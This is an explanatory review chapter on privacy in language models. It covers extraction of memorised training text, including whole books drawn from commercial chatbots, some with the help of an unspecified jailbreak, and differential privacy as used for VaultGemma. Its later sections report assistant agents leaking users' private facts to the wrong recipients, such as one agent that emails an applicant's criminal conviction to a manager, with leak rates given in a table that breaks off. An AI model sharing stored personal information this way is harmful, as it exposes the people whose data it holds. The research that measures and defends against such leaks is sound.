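A successful membership test shows that a developer trained on a text, but not whether a user could get the text out of the model. A novelist worried about free copies, or a patient whose notes are in the training data, may care more about the second question. Researchers study it through extraction, which means getting a model to output training text word for word or nearly so. If this works, they say the model has memorised the text.

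### The fifty-token test

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix). Fifty tokens are about 38 English words. The test usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prefix always gets the same continuation. Google, Meta and others have published the share of texts their models complete in such tests.

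Most chatbots sample their replies instead, and users can ask the same thing many times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a text is to come out at least once in n tries. (Jamie Hayes also led the membership study with 4,000 comparison models.)

Let p be the probability that one sample reproduces the whole suffix. One sample then misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one match is therefore

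1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a chance of at least q, an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

The researcher can calculate p without drawing all these samples, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. A single pass through the model provides all of these probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not have to write from left to right. In either case, the researcher needs the token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

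A greedy test can miss a leak, as happened with one passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on the open model Pythia 12B. The correct token was the most likely one at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix, but the second most likely at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token, the rest of the text diverged, and the test found no leakage. Given the correct 37th token, the correct token was again the most likely one at every later position. Sampling had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the suffix on each try, so the chance of seeing it at least once was 83% in ten tries and 97% in twenty.

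The greedy test can also overestimate leakage. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, but ordinary sampling does so with probability p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user would need about 194 tries on average.

Both errors appeared when Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. The greedy test extracted 1.3% from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With enough samples, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. But the smaller model needed about 17 tries before 1.3% of the passages had at least an even chance of appearing. The choice of test also changed which model leaked more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling, whatever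 the number of tries.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no values of n and q above which a text counts as leaked. Someone who extracts a credit card number can check whether it works, so one success in thousands of tries may do harm, whereas a stock phrase harms nobody even if it appears every time. Providers can also keep n small by limiting each user's requests.

### Whole books from commercial models

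The standard test works poorly on commercial chatbots, because developers have trained them to answer messages instead of continuing the text they receive. It also covers only 50 tokens, while a copyright dispute may concern a whole book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues therefore designed a different measurement in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, all of which now have successors. They supplied only a short passage from the start of each book, and the model had to produce the rest. They used a jailbreak on two of the models, while the other two complied without one.

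Small changes are almost inevitable in a text of this length, so the researchers count near-verbatim matches. Their software finds passages in which the output agrees with the book and joins neighbouring passages separated by only a few words. It then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. If m is the number of matching words in the remaining passages and B the number of words in the book, then

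near-verbatim recall = m / B

Suppose a model reproduces the first 300 words of a 1,000-word story with four scattered words changed, paraphrases the middle, and later reproduces a separate 60-word passage. The first passage contributes 296 words and the other two contribute nothing, so recall is 29.6%. The software also ignores passages that are out of order and counts each part of the book only once.

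The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with one result for *A Game of Thrones* as a contrast.

| Model | Recall, Harry Potter | Longest passage, Harry Potter | Longest passage, A Game of Thrones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 1,091 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 138 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 836 words |
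| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 0 words |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text, since 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words. The books are not a representative sample, because the researchers mainly chose ones that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily.

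Ahmed and colleagues do not treat the table as a ranking of models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they mostly report the single run that recovered the most. A model may score low because it memorised less, its safeguards worked better, or the settings suited it badly. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the same objection to comparisons of attack success rates. A fair ranking would need many more books and runs, under the same conditions for every model.

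### Why extraction gives only a lower bound

A measurement can fall far below what a model has memorised, as GPT-4.1's result of 4.0% shows. In the main experiment, the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive procedure, which used more of the books' own text, recovered more from the same model. GPT-4.1 must therefore have already memorised the additional text that was recovered.

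As with other attacks, testers can only report the leakage they find with the prompts they try. The matching rule lowers the figure further because it doesn't count short or reordered passages. A report of zero detected memorisation, such as Google's for VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, therefore applies only to the prompts and matching rule used.

Recall also leaves out copying that changes the wording. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored 0%, although it kept the novel's characters and retold events from its opening. Ahmed and colleagues did not study such text systematically, but they note that copyright law covers more than near-verbatim copies.

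### What membership tests measure instead

In their membership study, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their attack identified a text and how easily the text could be extracted. They tested the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training members, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and computing the probability of the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success, which corresponds to a p of about 1 in 100,000.

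Membership attacks and extraction tests measure different quantities. In a membership attack, a slightly lower loss can be strong evidence that a text was in the training data, even if the text remains improbable under the model. Extraction depends on the text's absolute probability.

The invented letter from the previous section had a loss of 2.75, compared with an average of 3.00 for models trained without it. If those are average losses per token, the probability of 50 tokens of the letter is

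exp(−50 × 2.75) ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰

Membership tests don't measure how likely a model is to reproduce a text. A membership attack could give a 95% probability that a letter was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. A famous prayer might have a loss of 0.01 per token, so the model would have about a 61% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens. But because the prayer appears on thousands of training pages, a membership test on any one of them would not detect that the page was in the training data.

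The model had only 140 million parameters and saw its data once, so it had memorised very little that anyone could extract, which may partly explain the missing correlation. Repetition helps both extraction and membership inference. In the extraction study, phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract. The two measures might therefore overlap more in a larger model with many repeated texts. Still, a text can be in the training data even if extraction fails, and a successful membership test does not show that users can read it.

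### When a match does not show memorisation

A model can also produce a text without having memorised it. It can continue a list of consecutive numbers after seeing the first few, and a standard legal disclaimer has few plausible endings. It might correctly guess an employee's email address from their name and the company's usual format. The employee may object as much as if the model had memorised the address, but the address need not have been in the training data.

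Taking more samples also makes chance matches more likely. Hayes and colleagues therefore repeated their test on 10,000 emails from another collection, which the model had not trained on. When they allowed 500,000 tries and required a 90% chance of a match, the rate was 4.4% for the Enron passages and 0.3% for the unseen emails. If the two collections are equally predictable, about one in fifteen of the Enron matches would have occurred without memorisation. That is a big assumption, because the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters.

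Ahmed and colleagues have no access to the companies' training data, so they treat long matches as evidence of memorisation. Their minimum of 100 words is well above the 38 or so in the standard test, and a model is extremely unlikely to produce that much of a particular novel by chance. They also ran the right kind of check, though on only one book. They tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

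The most direct way to check for memorisation is to compare the model with one trained without the text. If the second model assigns the same probability to the suffix, the match shows only that the text is predictable. *Hubble* provides pairs of models for this comparison, one trained with the inserted texts and one without. For a commercial model, outsiders can at least make sure that the words do not come from the context, since a chatbot can copy a poem from a web search without having memorised it.

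### Removing a text and removing a subject

If a model has memorised something it should not have, the developer may try to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. For a single record, unlearning has an exact definition. Let T be the training procedure, D the dataset, D − x the same dataset without record x, and U the procedure that removes x from a trained model. Then U is exact if, for every set O of possible models,

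Pr[ U(T(D), x) ∈ O ] = Pr[ T(D − x) ∈ O ]

Nobody could then tell from the model whether the developer had removed the record or had never used it. Retraining from scratch without the record meets the definition, but for a large model it could cost millions of dollars per request. Weaker definitions let the two probabilities differ by up to a factor of exp(ε) plus a small slack δ, as in differential privacy.

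Under this definition, the goal of removal is to make a text about as probable as it would be in a model that never saw it, rather than as improbable as possible. For the invented letter, that means bringing the loss back to about 3.00. If a developer raised the loss to 6.00, the model would be even less likely to output the letter, but an outsider with comparison models could see that someone had treated it specially.

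Exact unlearning can also leave a model able to reproduce the content. In the earlier example of a news report on thirty websites, a developer could remove one copy and the model might still recite the report. That would meet the definition for that record without helping a person named in the report.

A request to remove a subject, such as everything about Harry Potter, has no comparable definition. The developer must decide whether it covers only the novels or also reviews, encyclopaedia articles and news stories about children named after the characters. Each choice gives a different dataset, and so a different retrained model to compare with. The boundary is even less clear for dangerous knowledge, because a capable model may be able to work out a missing fact from permitted ones.

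Testers therefore often ask questions about the subject and check whether the model can still answer. A model may fail to answer because the knowledge is gone, because it has learned to refuse, because a filter blocks the reply, or because the tester didn't ask the right question. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter even though it still contained the text. A tester with access to the weights can learn more by computing the probability of the passage directly, which works even if the model refuses to write it. They can also fine-tune the model briefly on unrelated text. If the model then produces the passage, the weights still contained it.

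### Nine German songs

Who is liable can depend on these definitions. According to Ahmed and colleagues, American courts found in two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, that training a language model can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. In both cases, the court noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

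GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had such evidence against OpenAI. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of 11 November 2025, concerns the lyrics of nine German songs and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a certain song were. They switched off web search in the custom chatbots they used, so those answers could not come from a website. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

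The Munich regional court held that comparing the original lyrics with a chatbot's answer to a simple prompt can prove memorisation. It also held that memorised lyrics inside a model are a reproduction under German copyright law, even if nobody can identify the parameters that store them. OpenAI could therefore be liable for the model as well as for its answers. The chatbot had returned altered versions of the lyrics, so a test that required 50 identical tokens might have missed some of them.

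According to the judgment's headnotes, responsibility for an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not when the prompts are as simple as GEMA's. A claimant who needed a jailbreak or thousands of samples to extract the text might therefore have a weaker case about the output, even if the model had memorised the text just as well.

The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music, in a judgment that was also not yet final. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again treated memorisation as copying and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores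 music imperfectly. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

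## What does differential privacy guarantee for text?

Extraction tests give a lower bound on leakage, while differential privacy gives an upper bound. The upper bound applies only to the privacy unit the developer chose. In a table of patients, the obvious unit is one patient's row, but text has no obvious unit because a secret may take up half a sentence or be spread across years of letters.

### Clip, add noise, keep count

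The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the developer averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. A page with somebody's card number may have an unusually large gradient and pull the weights strongly towards itself. DP-SGD limits this pull in a few steps, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out in a general form:

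1. Draw a batch at random, so that each example has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately, and shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the sum, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights with this noisy average, and repeat with a new batch.
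5. Calculate the ε and δ for the whole run.

If the batch has B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, the noisy average is

(1/B) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|) + σ × C × z ]

Here |gᵢ| is the length of a gradient, z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the amount of noise.

In a model with only two weights and a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The first gradient was ten times as long as the second before clipping and is twice as long afterward. Adding or removing any one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

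Every update still reveals a little about the examples in its batch, and these small privacy losses accumulate. Software called a privacy accountant computes a tighter total than the sum of each step's ε, which greatly overstates the loss over thousands of steps. The calculation also takes into account the random choice of batches, since an outsider doesn't know which updates used a given example.

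### What VaultGemma promises

VaultGemma is a Google model with 1 billion parameters, and at its release in 2025 it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words.

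This guarantee limits every membership attack on a sequence. If TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates, the definition of differential privacy implies

TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

For ε = 2, exp(ε) is about 7.4, so an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can find at most 7.4% of the members, whatever their method or computing power. This worst-case limit is not especially strict. An attacker who initially gives membership a 50% chance could, in principle, become 88% sure of it.

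Sinha and colleagues also ran the standard fifty-token extraction test on about a million samples of the training data. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. They detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model but not in VaultGemma. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) objects that this test probably missed the sequences that the model was most likely to memorise. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so the test covered fewer than one in ten thousand.

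A sequence is also an arbitrary piece of text, because the developers' software packs short documents together and cuts long ones into several sequences to save computation. The developers also repeated documents from their better sources, so some occur up to seven times in the training data, although they repeated most sources fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee, so the ε of 2 applies to one copy of one sequence, and the protection for a whole document can be weaker.

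### Secrets without borders

A better way of dividing the text would not fully solve this problem. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that secrets in language have no clear borders. In one of their examples, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply, in which he asks about custody of her children, remains. If the developer deletes the whole conversation, Bob still tells Charlie about the divorce in another conversation, which Alice took no part in.

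A secret can also belong to many people and come up many times. Employees may send each other the company's credit card number for years. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Differential privacy protects such secrets least, because it allows a model to learn what many records have in common, such as a password that a whole office uses and repeats in its email.

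The basic rule for groups of records shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for k records together the guarantee is

( kε, δ × (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1) )

If a secret appears in five of VaultGemma's sequences, kε is 10 and δ rises to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the earlier inequality no longer limits the true positive rate of an attacker with a false positive rate of 1%. Applying the definition to non-members still rules out a true positive rate above 99.996%, but this excludes only near-perfect attacks, so the guarantee is very weak.

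VaultGemma does not necessarily leak secrets that appear five times. The rule for groups holds for any differentially private computation, so it does not account for how DP-SGD works. Chua, Huang and colleagues note in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, and they use one in their experiments. Brown and colleagues also accept that actual leakage is often well below the provable bound. Researchers can measure some of this leakage by planting invented secrets. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does this for VaultGemma and three other models, with secrets that occur 1, 10 or 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

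Brown and colleagues would prefer a guarantee for each secret instead of each record. But somebody would then have to decide where every secret begins and ends, and a large part of differential privacy's appeal is that nobody has to judge what the data mean. They conclude that developers should train public models only on text that people meant to be public, which would exclude much of the web. Their argument is weaker for secrets that stay in one place, such as a person's search history, which they agree differential privacy can protect.

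### Protecting a person instead of a sequence

A developer can get closer to what people expect with user-level differential privacy, which treats all the text from one person as the privacy unit. The choice of unit matters most for people who write a lot. Chua and colleagues studied about 240,000 of the Enron emails, where the median sender had written two and the most prolific 5,049. With a guarantee of ε = 1 for each email, the basic rule gives the median sender ε = 2 and the most prolific one ε = 5,049.

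Chua and colleagues compared two ways to give every sender the same protection. A developer can keep at most k emails from each person and add enough noise to hide all k. Or the developer can sample people instead of emails at each training step, average the gradients of each person's emails, and clip that average. Neither method was always better. The table shows the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model (lower is better) after fine-tuning with the first method and k = 10. For the book summaries, the protected unit is a book instead of a person.

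| Fine-tuning data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| Book summaries | 27.3 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 25.6 |

The cost was large for emails and small for book summaries, so a developer cannot predict it from ε alone.

Counting an email as only the sender's data leaves out the people who received it. If Alice writes to Bob, "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well", the sentence reveals that Bob had surgery. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns each message to its sender and all its recipients. Under this definition, replacing the text of every email Bob ever sent or received would only slightly change how likely training is to produce any particular model. This nearly answers Brown and colleagues, but it doesn't protect Alice in the conversation where Bob and Charlie discuss her.

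To apply the definition, the developer has to choose messages so that nobody takes part in more than k of them. Finding the largest such selection is computationally hard, so Ganesh and colleagues go through the messages, starting with those that involve the fewest people, and keep each one unless it would put somebody over the limit. They tested this method on 1.9 million scientific abstracts, treating each abstract's authors as the people to protect. With a limit of two abstracts per author, it kept about 370,000, within about 1.3% of the largest possible number.

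The other abstracts were not used for training. The selection favoured papers with few authors, but abstracts with many authors were more useful for training in these tests. This bias did about as much damage as dividing ε by 1.4 or more.

These methods also need a list of the people connected to each text. Email programs and chat services have one, but a web page may have no named author and may mention dozens of people. Developers can therefore offer person-level guarantees when fine-tuning on messages. VaultGemma was trained on web pages, code and scientific articles, and its developers offered a guarantee for sequences instead. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, recommends protecting at least a whole user where possible. It warns that a guarantee for single examples may not stop a model from memorising something that many of a user's records contain,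 such as a bank account number. Researchers who use a smaller unit can at least state it plainly, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) does in noting that its guarantee protects "one prompt, not one person".

### What the noise costs

Random noise makes the gradient less accurate, and the problem is worse for larger models because noise is added to every weight's gradient. VaultGemma's developers set σ to about 0.61. With one billion weights, the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of about 19,400 × C. Averaging over a batch of 1,000 sequences would reduce the noise to about 19 × C, but the average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than C, so the model would learn almost nothing. The developers used batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduces the noise to about 4% of C.

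McKenna and colleagues studied how to balance these quantities. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels to fill in missing words. They then predicted the loss from model size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. With a privacy accountant, they could convert that ratio into a value of ε for a dataset of any size.

Their results differ sharply from the rules for ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Larger batches and more steps make better use of the remaining computation. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private models usually train on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. VaultGemma fits this pattern. Over 100,000 steps, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter,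 so it trained on each sequence about four times on average.

Extra computation eventually stops helping unless the developer also adds data or raises ε. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, they suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

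These estimates assume that each person contributes one sequence, so they depend on the choice of privacy unit. VaultGemma could reach ε = 2 partly because its developers counted 12.7 billion sequences as separate units. Grouping the same text by author would have left far fewer units, making each one's contribution harder to mask. The scaling laws seem reliable at this size, since an adapted version predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

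The finished model is much weaker than a recent model of the same size. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Task | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | Questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

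GPT-2 dates from 2019. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in recalling facts.

### Fewer memorised facts, more invented ones

A gap in factual recall is expected because DP-SGD treats a date in an encyclopaedia and a diagnosis in a private letter alike. If either occurs in only one sequence, the model has to behave almost as if it had never seen it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to make up false facts instead of leaving out those they have not learned, which is more harmful than omission would be.

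They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at different levels of privacy on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave the model the titles of articles written after its original training and asked it to write each article. A program split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

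| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |

The differences from the non-private model are statistically significant, except for ε = 16 on AI articles when the researchers averaged by topic. They are fairly small, but so was the benefit of fine-tuning. On the AI articles, fine-tuning without privacy added 4.8 percentage points. With ε = 8, the score was slightly below the original model's, though this may be due to chance.

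Human raters also found the non-private model more accurate. Among the articles that the program had scored higher, they found support for 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. Although the non-private model was more accurate on average, the private model had lower perplexity on many science topics. Studies that measure only perplexity, as in the table of emails and book summaries, may therefore miss some of the accuracy lost through private training.

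The gap was larger when the developer had used differential privacy from the start. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, against 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3. On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as the largest GPT-2 model, even though GPT-2 was trained before the articles were written. VaultGemma and Gemma 3 also differ in data and training methods, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But a larger Gemma 2 model, trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, also scored well above it.

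Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions, spreading probability over more possible next tokens and making wrong ones more likely. They also tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it, using invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. A small GPT-2 model trained without privacy learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts at any frequency they tried.

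These thresholds probably do not carry over to large training sets, where a developer can reach the same ε with less noise relative to the batch. VaultGemma, for example, answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. But a model still learns what its training data repeat, so if the noise is low enough for it to learn a fact from a hundred documents, it may also learn a secret that a hundred emails repeat.

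Further training might teach private models to say when they don't know a fact. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this, but they expect it to reduce the harm without eliminating it, since ordinary models also invent facts.

### Private fine-tuning on a public model

Many developers avoid most of these drawbacks by starting with a model trained on web data without differential privacy, then using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. This greatly improves the accuracy of image classifiers. At ε = 8, a classifier trained only on ImageNet correctly labelled about 39% of test images. Another, pretrained on 4 billion web images, reached 86.8% at ε = 1, a much stricter guarantee.

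In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it with the right number. The company replies that it kept its promise, because the number came from a web page in GPT-2's pretraining data. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised his phone number.

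People can also end up in web data without knowing it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a chat about sensitive political topics, and the participants probably did not know it was public. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini worry that if "private" models leak such material, people will stop trusting differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

Defenders of the method can reply that private fine-tuning does protect the data it covers, which Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini do not dispute. If a hospital privately fine-tunes a public model on its patients' notes, the patients gain protection where they most need it, because membership attacks work much better on small fine-tuning sets than on pretraining data. Peter W. is no worse off, since anyone can already download GPT-2. The criticism applies more to the label than to the method, and a company could address it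 by stating exactly which data the guarantee covers.

They also object that researchers often test private fine-tuning on data that closely resemble the public data, so good results may not carry over to specialised fields such as medicine. Private models in a later study of medical images were nearly as accurate as non-private ones, although the study did not measure how much the pretraining contributed. Their last objection is that the largest pretrained models run only on a provider's servers. A hospital that protects the patients in its training data may still have to send new patients' notes to another company, and differential privacy in training does not protect those notes.

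VaultGemma avoids the objection about pretraining, but its guarantee covers only the pretraining data. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, promotes the model for building custom models that are "private by design". If a company fine-tunes VaultGemma on customers' emails without DP-SGD, the guarantee does not cover those emails. The company would have to use DP-SGD again during fine-tuning, and for a text that appears in both stages, the two values of ε add up.

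## Which privacy harms do not come from the training data?

Suppose a developer trained a language model only on novels published before 1900. The model would contain nothing about any living person, so membership tests and extraction attacks could reveal nothing private, and differential privacy would protect nobody. Users could still tell the model about their illnesses, and the company running it could store the conversations. An assistant built on the model could mention a user's illness in an email to the user's employer. A stranger could also ask the model to work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts.

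### What users tell a chatbot

The privacy working group in the Dagstuhl seminar report by Günnemann and colleagues observes that people tell chatbots far more intimate details than they would tell friends or doctors. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that chatbot conversations are not protected by a legal duty of confidentiality like the one doctors have, so a court can demand them as evidence.

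When Mireshghallah and Li reviewed the main providers' policies in September 2025, Anthropic was changing its rules so that it could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. It extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. Rating a reply with a thumbs up or down could keep a conversation stored for up to ten years. OpenAI kept "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. In May 2025, a US court had ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit to which those users were not parties.

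The longer a provider stores conversations, the more a breach can expose. Someone who sends 20 messages a day has 600 on file if the provider deletes them after 30 days, and 36,500 if it keeps them for five years. Conversations can also be exposed without an attack on a model. In January 2025, researchers found an open database of the Chinese company DeepSeek that held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. More than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became searchable on the web after users pressed a "share" button.

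*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that reconstruct parts of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic, so an eavesdropper may not need the stored text. Other attacks measure how quickly a service replies. Many providers save computation by reusing earlier work when two prompts begin the same way, so an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else has sent a prompt with the same opening.

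Providers can reduce these risks by storing less data, and users can reduce them by running a small model on their own computer. But a provider that stores nothing lacks the records it would need to detect a harmful task split across many conversations.

### The same fact, two recipients

People often want an assistant to use private information, so secrecy is the wrong standard for judging the assistant. Most researchers in this area instead use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information under the norms of a social setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features of a flow: its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about (the subject), the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

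*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a physician with a bank's loan officer. Suppose Maria has epilepsy and her assistant can read her medical files.

| | Booking an appointment | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria's assistant | Maria's assistant |
| Recipient | Neurologist | Loan officer |
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Conditions | In confidence, for treatment | To assess her credit |
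| Judgement | Appropriate | Inappropriate |

A filter for medical terms could not separate the two messages, because it would either block both or allow both. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the conditions as well as the recipient. The neurologist may use the diagnosis to treat Maria but may not sell it to an advertiser. If Maria asks her assistant to explain to the bank why she missed work last year, telling the loan officer about the diagnosis may become appropriate.

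Differential privacy avoids such judgements, but it cannot help here because the assistant needs the exact diagnosis to book the right appointment. Some tests of agents also avoid these judgements by ignoring who receives the information. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the AgentDAM benchmark counts any use of the sensitive data it supplies as a leak, which would include the message to the neurologist.

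### Assistants that remember

Many chatbots now store information about their users across conversations. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has John's job search in its memory and mentions it in an email to his current manager. Nobody has attacked the system, and the information is true and was useful in another conversation.

The CIMemories benchmark tests whether models share stored personal facts when they shouldn't. It uses ten invented users, each with an average of 147 personal facts on file and 49 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or an employer. Each fact is labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models on this benchmark.

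Sharma and colleagues extended CIMemories to conversations between two assistants, each with its own user's memories. Across 4,410 combinations of users and tasks, leakage rose up to threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six. Assistants that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. With six turns, a small Qwen model shared about 46% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of those it should have withheld, while a small Llama model shared 25% and 0.8%.

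Sharma and colleagues call this link between usefulness and leakage a structural feature of current systems. Their evidence comes from seven open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and tests of stronger agents suggest the link is weaker than they claim.

### Agents that send too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (*AgentCIScope*, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, a recruiter's assistant has to email an engineering manager an update on job applicants. The files include one applicant's disclosure of a minor criminal conviction from 2017, which the manager has no right to see. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra included the conviction in the email.

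The table shows six of the agents, with all figures in per cent. The framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
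| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9 | 45.0 | 54.1 |
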